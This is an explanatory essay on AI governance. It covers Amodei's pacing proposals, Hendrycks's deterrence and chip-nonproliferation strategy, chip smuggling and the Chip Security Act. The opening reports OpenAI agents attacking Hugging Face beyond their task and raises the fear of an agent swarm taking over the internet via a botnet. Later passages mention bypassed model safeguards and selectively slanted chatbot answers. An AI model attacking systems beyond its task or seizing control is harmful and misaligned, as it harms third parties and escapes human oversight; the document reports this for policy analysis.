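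Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that AI companies keep training models while outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

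In a second essay, in November, Amodei called for legislation that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to build its successor. It would also let the government block training or release if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

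The wait could use up much of the American lead if China didn't adopt it too. At 90 days per generation of models, the delay over two generations could reach six months, the lower end of Amodei's estimate of the lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because companies could continue other research while they waited.

Amodei wants to slow China down by other means. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese remote access to data centres. He also wanted tougher action against distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs to imitate it. The extra lead would let American companies be more careful.

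His position has changed less than it might seem. In 2024 he wanted democracies to lead so that they could defend themselves and set the terms of a bargain. He still wants them to lead, but now also wants them to use part of the lead for safety research, as Aschenbrenner had suggested.

A country may not be able to restrict its rival's industry and win its cooperation at the same time. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes these as the safety community's two main policies on China and proposes, in its subtitle, to "trade throttling for pacing". The United States could then offer to lift restrictions in exchange for cooperation. This would work only if the United States were willing to lift some of them and China valued that more than the chance to catch up.

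American critics doubted Amodei's motives or his ability to bring about a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic wanted to help set the pace of a race it was winning. Sacks called the legislation an attempt to impose costs that only large companies could afford. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. That would be a reason for binding rules, which Amodei also wanted, but Congress had passed none eleven weeks after his first essay.

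### Competing without seeking a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues did not want countries to fall behind while deterring each other, so the competitiveness part of their strategy covers the economy, the armed forces, the law and political stability.

*Superintelligence Strategy*'s main economic proposal was to make advanced AI chips in the United States. Most come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a blockade or invasion could cut off the American supply. The paper predicted that as AI takes over more work, a country's power will depend increasingly on how many chips it has and how good its AI systems are. It also proposed making immigration easier for AI scientists.

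For the armed forces, they recommended drones with a secure domestic supply chain and the careful use of AI in command systems, with people keeping meaningful control. They also wanted laws for AI agents, which are systems that act on someone's behalf. These laws would be based on duties that human agents already have, such as taking reasonable care not to harm others and being loyal to the person they represent. Governments would also have to limit disruption from automation and could use AI to make better decisions.

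Whether this is compatible with deterrence depends on where competition becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished a strategic monopoly, which would let a state defeat even a nuclear power, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let it subdue its rivals in most conflicts but still leave it vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. Subnuclear dominance might come from a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure or from much better drones. Ordinary military competition could lead to it, and a rival might not wait to find out whether a strategic monopoly would follow.

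Drones and laws for AI agents need not cause much difficulty, since neither brings a state much closer to superintelligence. Chips do cause much difficulty, because a country can use the same chips for business software and for automated AI research. A domestic chip supply also removes a weakness that rivals could exploit to stop a dangerous project.

The earlier calculation shows both effects. With a possible gain of 30 and a possible loss of 20, sabotage had to be more than 60% likely to succeed to deter a bid. Suppose ordinary AI now makes holding back worth 5 instead of nothing. The state should hold back if

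30(1 − q) − 20q < 5,

where q is the chance that sabotage succeeds. The threshold falls to 50%, so prosperity makes the state easier to deter. But suppose the rival has a 0.8 chance of detecting the project, and better supply chains cut its chance of stopping a detected project from 0.9 to 0.6. Then q is only 0.48, and the bid is worthwhile again.

A state can compete and still be deterred if its projects remain visible and open to disruption. It could publish what its data centres are for, invest in factories and applications, and keep humans in charge of AI research. But it would have to limit its security and its automation of that research, both of which commercial competition pushes companies to increase.

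Deterrence also does nothing about the gradual loss of control that Hendrycks described in 2023, in which competition pushes companies to hand more and more decisions to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* extends this to armies, until nobody could switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or leaving the country undefended. Hendrycks and colleagues add to this pressure by advising states to adopt AI to stay competitive. Their safeguards are human control and legal duties, but a state in a close contest has reason to weaken both.

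### Persuading developers to stop or keeping the responsible ones ahead

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reported a similar dispute about companies. Safety advocates disagreed over whether to persuade AI developers to stop advancing capabilities or to keep those considered most responsible in the lead.

Anthropic is the usual example of a responsible leader. Amodei calls his approach a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells recruits who joined because of such a practice to let the companies they turned down know, and says those companies then usually take more interest in it. He also rejects a complete stop, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as calling "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states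 might build powerful AI first.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic may prompt its competitors to copy its safety practices, but it also prompts them to race to match its models. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for being first. Mowshowitz also considered even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he saw little benefit in others copying them.

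Katja Grace (2026), a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She saw little risk that a society that stopped would never start again. She compared that fear to refusing to let someone put out the fire you are burning in because you might never get warm again.

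According to Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe it is no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones.

The two sides disagree partly about how much a leading company can do alone. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists the ability to hold back AI development as one of three things that make it safer, along with better safety methods and better estimates of risk. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was giving his own view. A lead gives a company time to hold back, but Amodei thought the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model could use up much of such a lead. The year or two Amodei wanted for alignment research would have to come from an agreement or a law.

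Similarly, a company that stopped alone while its competitors carried on would lose its lead and perhaps its influence, and the danger would remain. Persuasion could still help if it reached several companies at once or built support for a law. AISN #85 favoured neither approach when introducing the dispute. Elsewhere in the issue, CAIS argued that blocking new data centres might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe and that rules on AI development itself may be needed.

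CAIS soon took a clearer position by leading the MisAnthropic Statement, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accused Anthropic of cultivating a responsible image while racing towards superintelligence, weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. By the time CAIS published its newsletter *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people had signed, including winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. In the newsletter, CAIS added that Anthropic had gone further than any other company in automating AI research.

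CAIS therefore rejected the idea that Anthropic's leadership makes the race safe. This is consistent with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposes a monopoly even by a country that promises to use it well. But Hendrycks and colleagues had also written that voluntary pauses by industry could not end the competition between governments. Criticising Anthropic may reduce goodwill towards the company and build support for regulation, but on CAIS's own account of that competition, it would not stop the race.

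CAIS's evidence does not fully support some of its claims. It described Anthropic's leadership as "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety organisations and suggested that fear of losing money keeps critics quiet. But CAIS received its early money mainly from Open Philanthropy, and later from other donors. Its claim that Anthropic has gone furthest in automating research is also hard to check, since companies publish different measures. Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, which gives readers another reason to look for independent evidence.

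### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. His statement supports the view that a lead gives a country bargaining power, though he had reason to credit American strength. He expected the two governments to discuss keeping the most powerful models away from non-state groups, which Hendrycks had identified as a shared interest.

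In September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange expected around November. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reported no agreement on slowing development, and neither government's announcement mentioned export controls or distillation. Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

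An incident channel could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, so it would be useful under both MAIM and a slowdown. It does not set limits or provide for inspections. China's ambassador to the United Nations called for more cooperation but criticised powers that try to keep a technological monopoly. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called pacing a "Cold War tactic". It would be hard to persuade a government with that view to accept a slowdown that preserves the American lead.

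The table lists each strategy's most important premise and the evidence that would count most heavily against it.

| Strategy | Key premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | Wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers | Attackers cause catastrophic harm faster than defenders can respond |
| Voluntary moratorium | Rivals will stop without enforcement | A state continues in secret after promising to stop |
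| American monopoly project | The United States can finish first without losing control or provoking an attack | China sabotages the project, or the developers cannot control the AI |
| Lead for democracies (Aschenbrenner, Amodei in 2024) | The lead is long enough to use for safety and bargaining | Rivals stay only months behind, or refuse a bargain they cannot trust |
| Enforced halt (MIRI) | Nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods | Reliable alignment of much more capable systems, or a way to build them that inspectors cannot detect |
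| Negotiated slowdown (AI Futures Project, Amodei in 2026) | Extra time makes AI much safer, and rivals will accept limits they can check | Safety research stalls despite the extra time, or China rejects every workable limit |
| Deterrence with competition (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Rivals can detect and stop a bid for dominance while tolerating ordinary AI development | A hidden or well-protected project succeeds, or states attack ordinary projects by mistake |
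| Responsible developers in the lead | The leader holds back when necessary, and others copy its caution | The leader keeps racing, or competitors copy its speed but not its safeguards |

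## Treating AI chips like enriched uranium

Threats of sabotage work by changing a government's intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect such threats to work on terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they called rogue actors and considered less predictable. The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore tries to limit what these actors can do, through compute security for AI chips, information security for model weights and research secrets, and AI security for the models that companies let the public use.

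Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", which means knowing where each one is. The precedents are controls on materials for weapons of mass destruction. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their exports of nuclear materials, and members of the Australia Group do the same for the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. Suppliers measure a shipment before and after transit, and allies warn each other about suspicious buyers.

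"Superintelligence Strategy" expresses the hope that China would cooperate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. If the United States guarded its chips as carefully, China might guard its own for the same reason. But the paper's main example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips on to China. The paper therefore treats China both as a possible partner in keeping chips from terrorists and as a destination that some chips should not reach. American policy has since concentrated on keeping those chips out of China.

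### Model weights and the virology red line

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without the developer's knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues worried about employees as well as hackers. A foreign government might pressure a researcher who visits home, and some staff might publish weights because they think technology should be free to all.

The remedies start with ordinary office security, such as automatic screen locks and access to the weights only for people who need it. Companies could also announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that they had hidden backdoors in their weights, so that a thief would be afraid to use them. Governments would warn companies about dismissed employees who posed a high security risk, and would require them to hire testers who try to break in. The paper also recommends loosening anti-discrimination laws that limit background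 checks. That change would probably hurt researchers with family in China the most.

Companies would need security that could stop a well-funded terrorist group or a disloyal employee. Hendrycks and colleagues considered security against a superpower implausible, partly because companies would lose foreign staff. They wrote that Chinese nationals made up at least a tenth of the researchers in most American AI companies.

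They also thought it might be far worse for a dangerous model's weights to become public than for a rival superpower to steal them. A government that steals weights has reasons to keep them to itself, but nobody can recall weights once they are on the internet. They proposed an international red line against releasing the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. They chose biology because pathogens reproduce and can't be reliably controlled. The precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention.

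A breach of this red line would be easier to detect than a secret weapons laboratory, because anyone could download the model and test it. But detecting it after release would be too late, so governments would have to test models beforehand. They would also have to remove a model's refusals before testing it, because users could remove them too.

The threshold was already close when the paper came out. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI did not publish o3's weights, but other developers publish theirs. In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* reported that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, ranked sixth in tests of text capabilities and did poorly in all but one area of safety. A red line that only the United States observed would not apply to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

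Legitimate virologists could still use capable models on the developers' own computers, and AI security covers the safeguards for this use. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests that it is working on weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some systems had withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone bypassed these defences. Under know-your-customer rules, a verified virologist would get answers that a new anonymous account would not.

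They wanted compulsory government tests of these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is secret, but they opposed licensing models because best practice changes every year. They preferred instead to presume that developers were partly responsible if someone used their AI to cause great harm. SB 1047 had relied more on duties that the state would enforce.

Developers did not always apply such safeguards strictly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 was among the three safest leading models on the Center's Risk Index, but it scored 80 for answering hazardous virology questions, where lower scores are safer.

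### From the factory to the scrapyard

Compute security begins with records. The seller of an advanced chip would apply for a licence that identifies the chip, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good track record could skip the application if they reported every resale or move. Officials could then check what they find against the resulting register.

Inspectors would visit data centres and count the chips. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could show that the chips were still there, and satellite images could help find undeclared data centres. Owners would also have to prove that they had destroyed old or broken chips. Otherwise, a company could report 500 working chips as broken and sell them privately.

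Chips can also do some of the checking. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested new firmware, the software closest to the hardware, for chips such as Nvidia's H100, which already has security features that companies use to protect their data. The firmware would use periodic authorisation, meaning a chip would need a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals to keep working. A chip that had been tampered with or moved without permission would not receive the signature and would stop working. Apple's customers can similarly disable a stolen iPhone.

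Networking limits would let a chip connect only to others on an approved list. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so a smuggler who bought small batches from different sources could not combine them. Firmware could also block training while letting people use finished models. Seals and motion sensors would detect physical tampering.

Periodic authorisation is probably the most effective of these measures, but it is also the hardest to accept. Whoever issues the signatures can switch off AI services in another country, perhaps during a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the signing keys could do the same. Foreign buyers would have good reason to look for chips without this feature. Hendrycks and colleagues expected firmware to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but did not claim that it would stop all smuggling.

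### How a location check works

A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying quickly. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres satisfies

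d ≤ 300 × t / 2.

A chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is therefore no more than 300 km from the landmark. If a company licensed to use chips in Singapore sent them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a message from a Singapore landmark would have to travel 5,200 km there and back, which would take at least 17 milliseconds. The real delay would be longer, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond and cables do not run in straight lines.

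A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is a reason to inspect the chip but not proof of smuggling, because the network may just be busy.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Achieving that with one landmark would require a reply in about half a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be close to the data centre. Even that accuracy would not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait.

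Smugglers could try to extract a chip's secret key and leave a small computer in Singapore to answer location checks in the chip's place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports these checks but concedes that software is easier to fool than protections built into the hardware. It argues that the checks would still deter large projects, because the smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

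### How far the uranium comparison holds

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in some useful ways. Only a few companies can make them, officials can count them, and the amount matters. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* put Huawei's output at only 200,000 AI chips a year and yearly Chinese demand for one Nvidia model, the H20, at 1.8 million. These figures come from an advocacy group, but a gap that large would give the United States real power over supply.

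That demand also shows how many chips officials would have to track. Chips become obsolete quickly, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Rapid obsolescence helps controls because smuggled chips soon fall behind the newest ones, but it also leaves officials with many used chips to trace, which is why verified disposal is important.

An AI developer can rent chips in another country, whereas a bomb maker needs to have the uranium. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, citing the White House, said in the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. If those servers were licensed for Thailand, they would have passed every location check.

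The computing power needed for a given AI ability also falls over time, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little. If better methods cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train now would take about 370 in three years. This is consistent with the strong correlation between computing power and test scores, because developers with the most chips can still build the best models. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting who can build the most advanced models than at keeping a fixed ability, such as expert virology, out of reach for long.

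A terrorist group may not need to train a model. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous one, the group can download it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The red line on weights therefore matters more against terrorists than chip tracking does. Tracking mostly affects governments and companies that need thousands of chips. It could also stop a rogue state from collecting enough chips for a large AI project, since Hendrycks and colleagues thought such a project would undermine deterrence among the major powers.

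### Smuggling

The United States first placed sweeping limits on advanced chip sales to China in October 2022, but smugglers have kept selling them there. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, reached China illegally in 2024. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for tighter controls, cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth were smuggled in during three months of 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time.

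According to a US indictment described in Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), smugglers used hairdryers to remove serial-number labels from genuine servers and put the labels on dummies, while the real servers went to China. An inspector who checked only the labels would have found nothing missing, but the dummies could not have passed a location check that required the real chips' keys.

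In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The largest investigation concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting any to China.

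*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times account that the Commerce Department had investigated Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and that the case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which in effect blocks future chip shipments to the company.

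The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, is small for this task. In June 2025 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress for $303 million, which would fund nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). He called it the largest investment in the bureau's history.

### Legal sales to China

While investigators looked for smuggled chips, the government was deciding which chips China could buy legally. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China with reduced processing power to comply with American limits. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025 but soon relented. In December it also allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's previous flagship, to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee for the government. The H200 has about six times the processing power of the H20, according to the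 Center for AI Safety.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology and hold back its own chip industry. Critics at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that China's chip industry would grow anyway and that the American chips would strengthen Chinese AI in the meantime. Analysts at the Institute for Progress warned that the H200 would let Chinese laboratories train models on nearly equal terms with American ones.

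Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. The total is about six times the estimated number of chips smuggled in 2024. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 sales to China.

The approvals are easier to defend if the controls are meant to stop terrorists, since Tencent is a known buyer that officials can monitor, but they are a much bigger problem if the aim is to stay ahead of China. Officials cannot use tracking to decide which aim should come first, and even a perfect location check would not have affected a sale the government had approved.

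### The Chip Security Act and the Action Fund

Members of both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on 15 May 2025, ten weeks after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. The Senate version gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips. Officials would then study further measures, such as protection against tampering or ways to throttle a chip's performance, and could make them compulsory within two years, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A later draft, filed with the House Rules Committee, listed periodic visits to data centres as an acceptable way to verify location.

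The CAIS Action Fund published a case for the bill in September 2025, answered its critics in December and endorsed it on 2 March 2026. On 26 March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Fund did not necessarily change any votes, since the bill already had sponsors from both parties.

The Fund argued differently from Hendrycks and his co-authors, saying little about terrorists and a great deal about China, including its missile research and surveillance of Uyghurs. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke in the same terms in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), saying the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race". The Fund may have judged that members of Congress would respond more to China than to terrorism.

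*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends chips that stop working in an unauthorised place. The Action Fund gave up this part of the proposal, which was the most forceful. It promised that a location check could never switch off a chip and that a smuggled chip would keep working. It also told critics that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstated the protection, because the text it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them.

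Nvidia had objected to backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compared the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the American government a way to read private messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994. The cybersecurity center also doubted that location checks would be reliable on a large scale.

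The Action Fund replied that Clipper exposed the content of messages, whereas a location check would reveal only a chip's approximate position. Companies would keep that information to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Data centres with no outside connection could use audits instead. These are good answers on privacy. But the Fund also said, as reassurance, that the chip's owner would control the software, which could weaken the check because the owner may be the smuggler.

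The dispute over feasibility ended mostly in the supporters' favour. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia had announced its own location technology in December 2025, and supporters pointed to working prototypes on H100 chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The prototypes do not prove that checks will work on millions of chips whose owners may try to defeat them.

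Industry groups also warned that tracking would make American chips less competitive, but the Fund thought it would make them more competitive. Tracking could let officials approve more sales to trusted countries. Otherwise, they can prevent diversion only by restricting sales to whole regions, which gives customers there a reason to buy Chinese chips. This depends on customers preferring a tracked chip to the risk of getting no chip, which is plausible while China cannot make enough of its own. The cost to the government would be small, at $12 million up to 2031 according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), though chipmakers would have costs of their own.

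### Law and enforcement in late 2026

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese asset. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. The report brought new attention to chip controls just before Democrats won both houses of Congress.

On 16 November, Commerce issued a rule on rented computing power. It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the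 customer has its headquarters in the United States.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing power at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, in one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would need about two years to match the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, and more than ten to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 1047. The limit therefore allows for small customers but is too low to train a leading model in a useful time. It will become less strict as methods improve. A company could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres to run models it has already trained.

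The embargoed countries include Iran and North Korea as well as China, so the rule also covers the pariah states in the original strategy. Fedasiuk called the rule a major step but said everything would depend on enforcement. Data centres and exporters have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which is hard if a buyer uses shell companies to conceal its ownership.

At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software to track the location of its chips. It also signalled that it was open to limits on exports to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia can change this requirement later, whereas the Chip Security Act would impose a legal duty on all makers of advanced chips.

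Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill. They added the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. All three measures concern chips or the machines that make them, so none would stop a developer from publishing the weights of an expert-level virology model.

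## Advisory roles at xAI and Scale AI

Hendrycks has advised some of the companies that CAIS wants governments to regulate, including Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models, and Musk's xAI. In 2024 he also owned part of Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI safety tools. Schmidt and Wang, his co-authors on *Superintelligence Strategy*, had business interests in AI and defence.

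| Organisation | Hendrycks's role | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Safety adviser from July 2023 | $1 a year, no equity |
| Schmidt Sciences | AI2050 Early Career Fellow, 2023 | Research fellowship |
| Gray Swan | Co-founder, later an adviser | Equity until July 2024, then no pay or equity |
| Scale AI | Adviser from November 2024 | $12 a year, no equity |

### How the roles began

In 2021, while a doctoral student, Hendrycks predicted on an online forum that Musk would return to building advanced AI in 2023. Musk did, and Time's 2023 profile of Hendrycks describes what followed. When the press reported that Musk was planning a new company, the CAIS newsletter warned that another competitor would leave developers less time for safety. Hendrycks emailed Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, to ask how the company would approach safety. The exchange led to a recruitment process, and he met Musk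 only near its end.

Hendrycks stood by the newsletter's warning after he joined xAI. He told Time that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor, and that Musk had agreed "we should not try to win the extinction race". He expected Musk's resources to make xAI a leading developer whether or not he joined, so he preferred to advise it from the inside. CAIS did not depend on Musk for money at the time. VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* reported that Open Philanthropy provided over 90% of CAIS's funding.

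Hendrycks's role at Scale AI grew out of joint research. In November 2024 he told Goldman that he and the company had spent the past year evaluating the safety and capabilities of models together (*Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, 2024). CAIS and Scale collaborated on WMDP, Humanity's Last Exam, MASK and the Remote Labor Index. Scale could help recruit experts and pay for large sets of questions, which a nonprofit would struggle to do alone.

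Scale also had a commercial interest in this work. It sells training data to AI developers, who may buy more when a difficult benchmark shows them what their models still can't do. This gives Scale a reason to prefer tests that expose weaknesses its customers can pay to correct, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

Goldman saw a possible political benefit for Scale too. Hendrycks was close to Musk, who had backed Donald Trump's campaign and was about to join his administration. Scale already had a link to Trump through its managing director, Michael Kratsios, who had been chief technology officer in the first Trump administration.

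Hendrycks still held both roles on 27 October 2025, when he spoke at a technology conference that Observer (2025) covered. He had therefore continued to advise Scale after Meta bought 49% of the company that June and hired Wang to lead its superintelligence effort. In early 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced a takeover of xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. It is unclear whether Hendrycks was still advising either company by late 2026.

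Staff have also moved between the organisations. Devin Kim, who became president of CAIS in June 2026, worked on content understanding and on trust and safety systems at Scale before he joined xAI, according to CAIS.

### The Gray Swan stake

In 2024 Hendrycks had a financial interest in Gray Swan much larger than his adviser's pay. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July, while the CAIS Action Fund was campaigning for SB 1047. Three days later Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, accused him of a possible conflict of interest.

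The bill would have required outside audits of the largest AI models. Gorrell (2024) argued in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* that Gray Swan's tools seemed well placed to supply the kind of data auditors would need. He quoted the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, who said that CAIS had set up the Fund "partially" because Senator Wiener had contacted CAIS. By Gorrell's account, Hendrycks's organisation had helped write a bill that could bring customers to his company.

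Gray Swan answered on 25 July that it took no position on SB 1047, did not design its products to meet the bill's audit requirements, and would not become a compliance auditor (Gray Swan, 2024). Hendrycks would nevertheless give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

The company's answer did not fully remove the concern, because Gray Swan could have gained from the bill without auditing anyone. Developers legally required to assess their models would have had more reason to buy testing tools. But there is no sign that Hendrycks's stake shaped the bill. He had already recommended audits in his 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, and other safety researchers wanted them too.

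Hendrycks sold or gave away his shares before the legislature's final votes in August, which dealt with the financial problem. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* values the equity he gave up at about $20 million. The post is sympathetic to the bill and draws on anonymous supporters, and any valuation of a company that had just launched is uncertain. Even a small fraction of that sum would be far more than $13 a year. This is good evidence that Hendrycks was willing to lose money to protect his campaign, though he gave up the stake only after a journalist raised the issue.

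His xAI role created a different kind of conflict. SB 1047 would probably have applied to xAI, so he was helping to regulate a company he advised. In June 2024, *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) noted that people connected to Musk were behind the bill. Opponents could suspect that Musk wanted to burden his rivals, although the bill would have imposed the same duties on his own company.

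### What Hendrycks says he does

Hendrycks told the conference that much of the work is assessing whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and keeping the models below set limits. Once a model is below a limit, he said, the aim is to make the limit stricter. His early papers take a similar approach to hazards.

Hendrycks also measures political bias for both companies, including what he calls "covert activism", in which a chatbot presents accurate facts selectively. It might give only flattering facts about one politician and only damaging ones about an opponent. Observer noted that Musk promotes Grok, xAI's chatbot, as less "woke" than its competitors. Measuring bias is useful to the public whichever way a model leans, and CAIS has its own research on political manipulation by AI. But the work also helps Musk's marketing, so it is weak evidence of whether Hendrycks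 can persuade him to act against his own interests.

Neither role appears to give Hendrycks any formal power. An unpaid or nearly unpaid adviser can only recommend a delay. His main leverage is that he could resign and explain why, which would embarrass a company that had benefited from his name.

### What changed at xAI

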